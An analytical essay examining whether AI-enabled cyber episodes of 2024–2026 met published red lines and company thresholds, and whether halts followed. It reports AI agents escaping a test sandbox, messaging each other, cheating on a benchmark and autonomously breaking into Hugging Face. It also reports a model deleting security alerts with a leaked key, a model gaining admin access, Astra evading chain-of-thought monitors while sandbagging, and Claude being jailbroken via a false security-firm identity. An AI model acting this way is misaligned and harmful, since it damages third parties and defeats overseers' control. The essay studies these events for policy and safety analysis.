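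Measures less drastic than a halt need much less evidence. After the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier to detect similar activity and shared technical indicators with partners. Losses of a few million dollars can easily justify steps like these. A halt needs evidence that far larger losses are likely. Most of that evidence has to come from testing what the models can do, because loss data arrive late and include little about AI's contribution.

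## Whether any episode met a complete trigger

A single episode has to meet every element of a trigger. For example, a costly attack that a person carried out by hand does not cross IDAIS's red line, and neither does an autonomous attack that harmed nobody.

The table compares eight episodes with six triggers. The triggers mostly concern what an AI system can do, so each cell records whether the episode demonstrated that capability. "Partly met" means the episode showed at least one important element of the trigger but lacked another or left it in doubt. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's thresholds, even for the 2024 SQLite flaw.

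| Episode | IDAIS red line | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical | Meta Cyber 1 | Meta Cyber 2 | Karnofsky, vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, SQLite flaw (2024) | Not met: no attack | Partly met: a flaw, no exploit | Not met: no exploit | Not met: no network attacked | Partly met: zero-day, no exploit | Not met: a single find |
| Big Sleep, CVE-2025-6965 | Not met: defensive work | Partly met: a flaw, found from analysts' clues | Not met: no exploit | Not met: no network attacked | Partly met: zero-day, no exploit | Not met: a single find |
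| o3, Linux flaw | Not met: no attack | Partly met: an expert sorted the reports | Not met: no exploit | Not met: no network attacked | Partly met: zero-day, no exploit | Not met: a single find |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Not met: no victims | Partly met: automated search, no exploits | Not met: no exploits | Not met: no network attacked | Partly met: real flaws, no exploits | Unknown: no human baseline |
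| AISLE, OpenSSL flaws | Not met: no attack | Partly met: serious flaws, no exploits | Not met: no exploits | Not met: no network attacked | Partly met: zero-days, no exploits | Unknown: no human baseline |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Not met: owners consented | Partly met: exploits at scale, mostly for web flaws | Not met: mostly familiar flaws | Not met: no whole network taken | Partly met: exploits, mostly for easier flaws | Unknown: no human baseline |
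| Extortion campaign (August 2025) | Partly met: possible losses, a person directing | Partly met: many victims, a person directing | Not met: known methods | Partly met: ransom goal, a person directing | Not met: no known zero-day | Not met: no new flaws known |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Partly met: depends on the reading | Partly met: mostly automated, with approvals | Not met: known methods, approvals | Partly met: theft, with approvals | Not met: no known zero-day | Not met: no high-value flaws known |

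No episode in the table clearly met a complete trigger. In the first five rows, AI systems found flaws without attacking anyone, and XBOW attacked only websites whose owners had invited hackers. The intrusions in the last two rows had real victims, but the attackers used known methods, and people directed or approved the work. A system that could find flaws like those AISLE found and then carry out intrusions like GTG-1002's would have come much closer to meeting several triggers, but nobody demonstrated one in 2025.

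The table leaves out the thresholds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which depend on how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. Nobody measured this in any of the eight episodes, so most of their cells would be "unknown".

It is less clear whether the GTG-1002 operation met Anthropic's 2025 threshold, which covers models that greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic calls the operation highly sophisticated and largely automated, but spies usually try to leave a victim's systems running, so it may not count as destructive. However, the threshold's examples include intrusions that are hard to detect, so Anthropic could have interpreted the wording either way. Anthropic doesn't mention the threshold in its account of the campaign.

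### GTG-1002 under four readings of the IDAIS line

Whether GTG-1002 crossed IDAIS's line depends on what "autonomously" means and on what counts as harm. On a strict reading, an attack is autonomous only if no person makes a decision after it begins, while on a loose reading the AI need only take most of the steps without a person. Harm could mean only lost money or also include stolen secrets.

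| | Only lost money counts | Stolen secrets count too |
|---|---|---|
| **No human decisions** | Not crossed: people approved key steps | Not crossed: people approved key steps |
| **Most steps without a human** | Unknown: no published losses | Probably crossed, if the secrets were important |

In the top row, the trigger was not met under the strict reading, because human operators approved the exploitation, the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and the final choice of data.

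On the loose reading, the campaign was autonomous, since Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by Anthropic's estimate. The financial loss is harder to establish. If five intrusions succeeded and each cost about $10 million, IBM's average for a US breach, the total would be about $50 million. Many people would call that serious. But Anthropic did not say exactly how many intrusions succeeded, some victims may have been outside the United States, and no victim has published its costs.

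The theft of secrets strengthens the case. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into high-value intelligence targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search databases and pick out proprietary information. This would meet the threshold unless the information was trivial, which outsiders can't judge.

The campaign probably meets the trigger under one of the four combinations of readings, but another combination fits the text better. IDAIS doesn't define "autonomously" in its line on cyberattacks, but under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" it forbids systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." If autonomy means the same thing in both places, an attack that stops for explicit approval is not autonomous. The wider reading of harm fits the text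 better, because "or equivalent harm" would add nothing if only money counted. Together, these readings suggest that GTG-1002 did, or may have done, enough harm to meet the trigger, but was not autonomous enough.

Under the strict reading, however, an attacker could avoid meeting the trigger by having someone click "approve" at every stage without looking. The victims would be no better off, so a government that wanted to prevent such attacks would have good reason to prefer the loose reading.

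The extortion campaign had clear financial stakes, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic contrasts it with GTG-1002 because people were still "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign. It came closer to a trigger on money, while GTG-1002 came closer on autonomy, and the two campaigns can't be combined to meet a complete trigger.

### What an attack can prove about ability

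IDAIS's line forbids AI systems from being *able* to carry out such attacks, so a single attack that met every element would prove that a system had crossed it. An attack with approval gates does not show whether the AI could have carried it out without them.

Some invented figures show how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose an attack has five gates, and at each one Claude's work is good enough to go ahead unchecked 70 percent of the time. If the outcomes at the gates are independent, 17 percent of attacks that succeeded with human help would also have succeeded without that help. With five successful intrusions, the chance that at least one would have worked without people is about 60 percent. If Claude's work is good enough only 40 percent of the time, the chance of at least one drops to about 5 percent. Anthropic considers Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which points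 towards the lower figure.

According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported." This doesn't prove that AI can't carry out such attacks, since attackers may keep people involved by choice, or that none have happened, since victims often can't tell whether an AI attacked them. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of such attacks doesn't remove the risk, since attackers already use AI to find flaws and develop exploits.

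Tests are a better way to establish that a model lacks an ability, though they can also miss one it has. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Its yellow line is an early warning, and its red line is the point at which developers should suspend development, deployment or both. No model crossed the yellow line in the cyber tests, which included capture-the-flag challenges and a task in which the model had to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit by itself.

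Two months later GTG-1002 was breaking into organisations with Claude Code. The two results can both be right, because the group had put a great deal of work into the software around the model. *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, by AI Risk Explorer, reports that language models fully took over 5 of 10 test networks and partly took over 4 more when they used Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into specific commands. Without it, they failed almost completely. A test of the model alone could therefore miss an ability that an attacker with good engineers would get out of it.

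### OpenAI's High threshold, the nearest miss

Among the company thresholds, the episodes came closest to OpenAI's High level, which requires neither a novel strategy nor actual damage. OpenAI lists two kinds of automation as ways to remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, but introduces them with "including", so other ways may also count. GTG-1002's operators arguably found another way, because if Claude did the work of about ten people, it removed a shortage of skilled labour.

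OpenAI's later description of High fits the campaign even better. On 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, OpenAI described High models as those that can either develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. The first criterion is stricter than the framework, while the second is looser because a model can assist with an attack without automating it. By the second criterion, Claude's part in the espionage campaign looks like High capability, though OpenAI was describing its own models and did not apply the test to Anthropic's.

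At the time, OpenAI had not rated any of its models High for cybersecurity. It had called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable but below the High threshold, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published on 18 December, describes GPT-5.2-Codex the same way. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future."

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It reached its December verdict because GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the third. In OpenAI's view, a model with a pattern of even occasional mistakes cannot carry out attacks at scale.

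GTG-1002's campaign counts somewhat against that view. Claude made frequent mistakes, but people caught enough of them for the group to attack about 30 organisations at once. The group got into only a handful of those organisations. An inconsistent model can apparently help attackers reach more targets, even if most of the attacks fail.

On 5 February 2026, seven weeks after the December verdict, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it could no longer rule High out, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to achieve the minimum result OpenAI had set on all three of its tests, one per skill.

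| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web software | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber ranges, scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading defences | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | Not High | Treated as High |

OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, and the score improved by only three percentage points. The company ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gain amounts to about 3 of 102 attempts. Scores on the capture-the-flag challenges did not change.

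The larger gain was on the cyber ranges. In one scenario the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had needed the testers to give them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 tries, so these results are poor evidence of consistency.

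These scenarios are also weak evidence about hardened targets. In one, detection rules temporarily locked the model out if it set off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex did so, then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log file and used it to enter the alarm system and delete the alerts. After OpenAI closed that route, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed the scenario.

OpenAI was right to call GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating a precaution. Irregular, an outside company, found that the model had clearly improved only at network attacks. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did better on those attacks, with a success rate of 100 percent. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the models with different agent software. Irregular also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of attacks with many stages and realistic constraints, and the model solved none of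 them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability. This is consistent with the earlier system card, because GPT-5.3-Codex is a specialised coding model. OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity therefore dates from February 2026, after all the 2025 episodes, and it led to safeguards on a model released the same day. Only the Critical level, which Astra later reached, calls for a halt.

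### Who thought that a line had been crossed

Anthropic made the strongest claims in 2025. It wrote that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", at which models had become useful for real operations. It based this on its tests, in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, and on its investigators' observations of attackers using those capabilities. It also called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI, but did not tie that claim to any red line or threshold.

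The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes the attack as the dawn of a new era, mainly because agents that work quickly and without rest let people do far more hacking. But it states that the attack was not entirely autonomous, since people checked the agents' work and redirected them. It also repeats Anthropic's original, uncorrected figure of thousands of actions per second.

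Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's investigation, agreed, telling CyberScoop that the campaign was the most autonomous misuse the company had seen but "not fully automatic or fully agentic." Anthropic and its critics therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested about how autonomous the campaign was, which is the question that matters most for IDAIS's line.

Some critics rejected Anthropic's announcement altogether. Security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing powerful and responsible, but that alone doesn't make its account false.

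Others accepted the basic facts but found them unremarkable. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne pointed out that programmers already used Claude Code to work faster and that many hacking tasks resemble programming, so it was no surprise that hackers benefited too. This is a good reply to the claim of a fundamental shift, but a weaker one to the claim that a model reached a capability threshold, since a model can do that through steady, predictable progress.

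Tiffany Saade of Cisco accepted that AI gave the attackers speed and scale, but asked whether that was enough and whether agents would also make attacks more sophisticated. Her distinction also applies to the triggers. More speed and scale could take a model to OpenAI's High level, but the second route to Critical requires a novel strategy, and nobody attributed one to GTG-1002.

The people who proposed the red lines were more restrained than the commentators. The Global Call's website lists workshops and diplomatic meetings in the months after the launch but does not mention a crossed line, although Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the call. At its London meeting in April 2026, IDAIS warned of unskilled attackers gaining state-level methods in the year ahead.

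## What counts as a halt

A halt stops all work that makes at least one AI model more capable, either permanently or until some condition is met. A company that keeps training a model in a more secure environment has paused only part of the work.

The table orders the possible responses by how much they restrict development. The first four restrict using a model, and the other five restrict developing one.

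| Response | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | Use by particular people | Anthropic, after the campaigns of 2025 |
| Adding safeguards | Particular kinds of use | OpenAI, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 |
| Limiting release | Use by anyone the company hasn't selected | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Withdrawing a product | Use by existing customers | Two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
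| Pausing some internal work | Tasks that fall short of a standard | OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 |
| Pausing one training run | One attempt at a stronger model | OpenAI's largest planned run, until 28 August 2026 |
| Stopping all work on one model | That model's development | An OpenAI research model, July 2026 |
| Stopping development at one company | Development of all its models | None |
| Coordinated international stop | Development of the most advanced models everywhere | None |

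Only the last three responses count as halts. No response to the episodes of 2024 and 2025 went beyond banning accounts and adding safeguards, such as the detection tools Anthropic developed after the extortion campaign.

One company could stop all its development without anyone else's agreement. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this would mainly change which company leads. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers to agree, along with rules on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it. Anthropic also says these developers would have to be in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

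Anthropic once pledged to pause alone if necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic retreated from the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue. That may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument because it would lose business by stopping.

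### Limited release and forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general use, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept building new models, and about two months later, on 9 June, it announced one of the same class for general use in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

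Three days after that launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order took away models customers already had, and it had the force of law, unlike anything OpenAI did that August. But export controls govern who may receive a technology and don't stop its owner from training a successor, so the 19-day withdrawal was not a halt either.

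Limiting a product's release or withdrawing it helps only if the danger comes from people outside the company. In July 2026, a model that no customer could use broke into another company's systems during a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws that agents try to turn into exploits. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions. The agents were not allowed to use the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with each other.

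OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet through the service and used it to leave each other messages. Agents that were stuck on a task began to look for solutions elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July, without any person telling them to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers.

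The difficulty of the test contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer from cheating in a simpler way, but some had read the published version of the test and expected the grader to check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. A few agents described the attack as unethical and took no part.

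Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security team received its own alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

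This attack was fully autonomous, since nobody approved any step of it. In the 2025 campaign, GTG-1002's operators had approved the main steps. The agents in this attack obtained limited private data and some passwords and keys, which is probably too little harm to cross IDAIS's line.

### Whether OpenAI had already crossed its line in July

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. Several safety experts argued that these models had reached Critical, and that OpenAI's framework therefore required it to stop developing them. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the research model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group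 the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the framework supported this.

The case for the first route to Critical is weak, because it requires zero-days against "many" systems and the agents used them against only two, the package service and Hugging Face. Johnson himself acknowledged that exploits of "all severity levels" might have to include something more serious, such as control of an operating system's kernel.

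The second route, a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal, fits much better. These agents had an even less specific goal, since they only had to pass a test. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI wrote that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems without seeing the source code, which is close to the framework's wording. The reduced safeguards are no reason to discount the result, because the framework calls for OpenAI to test models with almost no refusals. OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face's systems were not hardened, or that many agents pooling their work for days showed more ability than one model has.

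OpenAI made neither argument to Nolan. Asked whether the models met the Critical standard, a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. In its 26 August summary of that review, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" but didn't rate the research model. On 7 August, it had written that it assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

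On 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it, according to its technical report. This is the only response in these cases that amounts to a halt, though it affected only a few models and OpenAI did not present it as applying the Critical level. A Critical rating would have changed little for the research model, since it was already out of use. It would have mattered a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the evidence for rating Sol Critical is weaker because its agents partly repeated attacks that others had worked out.

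The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of applying its framework too loosely in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group said OpenAI had skipped the safeguards that a High rating requires against misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). The group also said California's SB 53 made such commitments legally binding.

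OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. OpenAI's framework mentions "long-range autonomy" in its description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards contains no such exception, so the Midas Project's reading was more natural. Johnson added in July that OpenAI could no longer use this defence, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days.

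### What OpenAI paused and what went on

Astra was a separate model, and OpenAI stresses that it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI also acknowledges that on 19 July another model from Astra's family, with different later training, gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

In early August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August it paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. Activities that met the requirements could continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually.

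Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider pauses. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table combines this account with OpenAI's other posts.

| Period in 2026 | What stopped | What went on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From about 20 July | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited, more secure form of code execution, restored "fairly quickly" | Hugging Face incident |
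| Two weeks, exact dates unpublished | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Not stated | Hugging Face incident |
| From 25 July | All work on the July research model and its derivatives | Work on other models | Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Astra work that met them | Possible Critical capability |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Both |

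Only the pause of 7 August followed directly from the Critical threshold. OpenAI says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident. If that pause began when the company discovered its role in the incident, it ended before the finding about Astra. The threshold accounts for some of what OpenAI did that summer, but a real break-in probably accounts for more.

The largest run is harder to classify. OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August, which suggests that it had not started, but wrote on 1 September that it had "restarted" the run. Holding back a run that hasn't begun is a delay, and its effect depends on when the run would otherwise have started. OpenAI also said that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so most of the delay affected those versions rather than the model about to go on sale.

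OpenAI reported that the pauses brought substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. When a serious alert goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it had paused or what share of its computing power those tasks normally used, so outsiders can't tell how much development slowed.

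Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a pause. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned that, in a separate incident, OpenAI had paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

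OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical four days later, while some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

### Astra and the words "halt further development"

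The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical safeguards, but doesn't state which development has to stop. Elsewhere, the framework ties those safeguards to the development of "the covered system", so the phrase most naturally refers to the model that reached the Critical level, rather than to all of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI did not stop work on Astra. On 18 August it reported that some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of tasks were still waiting. Whether this broke the commitment depends on when the duty to halt began and when OpenAI specified its standard.

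If the duty begins only with a formal designation, the framework never required a halt and the August pauses were voluntary, because OpenAI designated Astra on 1 September, when it considered the safeguards sufficient. This reading would let a company avoid a halt by postponing the designation until it was ready to continue. It is also hard to reconcile with the framework's requirement for extra safeguards during development for models that are only "forecasted to reach" Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

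If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced that day were the standard, so work that met them could continue. But it didn't publicly set out what Critical safeguards had to achieve until 1 September. They had to prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If that was the missing specification, all development of Astra should have stopped for the 25 days between those dates. OpenAI may have settled these requirements internally much earlier, but outsiders can't check that.

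The framework gives some support to a partial pause, because it calls for OpenAI's safety advisers to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, similarly said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Keeping some work going is also practical, because nobody can test a model's safeguards without running the model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. A halt need not stop such tests, since they don't make the model more capable. But training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, so safety training is hard to separate from training that improves capability.

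These are good arguments for writing a more flexible commitment, but weaker arguments about what "halt" means in the existing one. OpenAI chose the word when no model was near the threshold and it had nothing to lose by stopping. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and the designation two weeks later used the 2025 wording.

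The pause also had to achieve something, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra's safeguards were much better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

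However, monitoring became less dependable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including while deliberately doing badly on evaluations. OpenAI had made this kind of monitoring a condition for working with Astra, so the result weakens one of the safeguards that justified resuming that work.

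Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Toner's view, what matters is that a company takes enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called the effort legitimate but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

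Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, without announcing it at the time. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation. Like most of OpenAI's pauses, this one covered only part of the company's development and followed a model's actions rather than a test score.

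## Why no episode of 2024–2025 led to a halt

Anyone who argues from the published triggers that AI development should have stopped after the episodes of 2024 and 2025 needs five premises:

1. An episode met a trigger.
2. The trigger bound someone who could stop development.
3. Someone was in a position to establish that the episode had met it.
4. The prescribed response was a halt.
5. A halt would have reduced the risk.

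The first four premises concern whether anybody had a duty to stop, and the fifth concerns whether stopping would have been wise. A company might have promised a halt that would do no good, and someone with a low opinion of the triggers could still argue for a halt from the fifth premise alone.

No episode clearly met a complete trigger, though GTG-1002's espionage campaign probably crossed IDAIS's red line on one reading. Even if that reading is right, Anthropic would have had no obligation to stop.

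### Whom the triggers bound

IDAIS is a group of scientists and can't order a company to do anything. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines acknowledge that they have the same problem and that AI has no single global authority. They propose a treaty, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. No such treaty or inspectorate existed in 2025, and the campaign gave governments until the end of 2026 just to reach a political agreement.

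*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that UN efforts will have little effect while the main AI cyber powers refuse meaningful constraints on their capabilities. This is a serious difficulty because Anthropic believes the Chinese government sponsored the campaign, and that government would have to accept any agreement meant to prevent a similar one.

A company's policy can be stricter, but it binds only that company. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level did not cover Claude, so the relevant policy for GTG-1002 was Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, version 2.2 of that policy took effect in May 2025, four months before the company detected the campaign. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, from the start, the policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models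 reached the next capability level.

That pledge is the closest anyone in the case came to having a duty to stop. But Anthropic judged for itself whether the condition applied, and it could rewrite the pledge, which it did in February 2026, about five months after detecting the campaign. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it can't commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if others don't.

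Semafor quotes a board member who preferred this flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to it because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens. A company that expects commercial pressure has the same reason to make a promise it can't easily take back.

Laws may make such promises firmer. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the Midas Project is right about SB 53, the state can hold a developer to its own policy, but the developer still decides what the policy contains.

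### Who could establish the facts

Nearly everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its description of the attack from Anthropic's report when it wrote to the company in November to request testimony. The committee recognised Anthropic's central role in detecting the attack and, CyberScoop reports, commended the company for disclosing it.

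To decide whether the campaign crossed IDAIS's line, someone would have needed Anthropic's logs to judge the autonomy and the victims' records to judge the harm. Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude. The victims could see traces of an intrusion, but probably not whether a person or a model had chosen each step. The authorities that Anthropic informed may have combined the two kinds of evidence.

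Novelty is much easier to establish. OpenSSL's developers could check AISLE's reports against their own code and confirm that the flaws were real, without relying on AISLE's account of its AI. Competent outsiders could therefore have judged whether a trigger that depended only on finding zero-days had been met.

Relying on the developer also creates a bad incentive. Anthropic disclosed the campaign, including the model's failures, when disclosure carried no automatic penalty. If each disclosure could stop the company's research, its investigators would have a reason to look less hard, and its lawyers would have a reason to describe the findings more vaguely. A trigger for a halt therefore requires that someone other than the developer can inspect the logs.

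Three months before the campaign, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) had objected to this arrangement in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. They found it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to determine its cyber threshold, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond. Food and drug makers don't have the final word on whether their products are safe, and the Berkeley researchers saw no good reason to treat AI developers differently. They wanted governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

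The United States had an official tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the House Committee on Homeland Security that CAISI tested Claude models before release under voluntary agreements. He asked Congress to put the arrangement into law. CAISI could have helped establish what Claude was able to do, but a voluntary testing agreement doesn't give the tester power to stop a company's training runs.

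Independent research could fill part of the gap, but it needs money. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and concluded that work anticipating the misuse of AI receives too little support.

### Safeguards first

When a model met a threshold, most company policies called for better safeguards, and for a pause only if the company couldn't provide them. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was even looser. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

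Google applied its policy in 2025. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March, passed the early-warning level for Google's cyber threshold. A model reaches that threshold if its help could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might do so within a few months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

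Here, a developer's own cyber warning was triggered months before GTG-1002, but it didn't require a halt. Newman and colleagues thought that response plans had to include "saying no", but they were mainly concerned with the release of dangerous models. A developer could refuse to release a model and still continue training it.

A better argument for a pause is that Anthropic had promised one if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards, and a safeguard isn't adequate if a false identity can defeat it. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the attacks as defensive tests.

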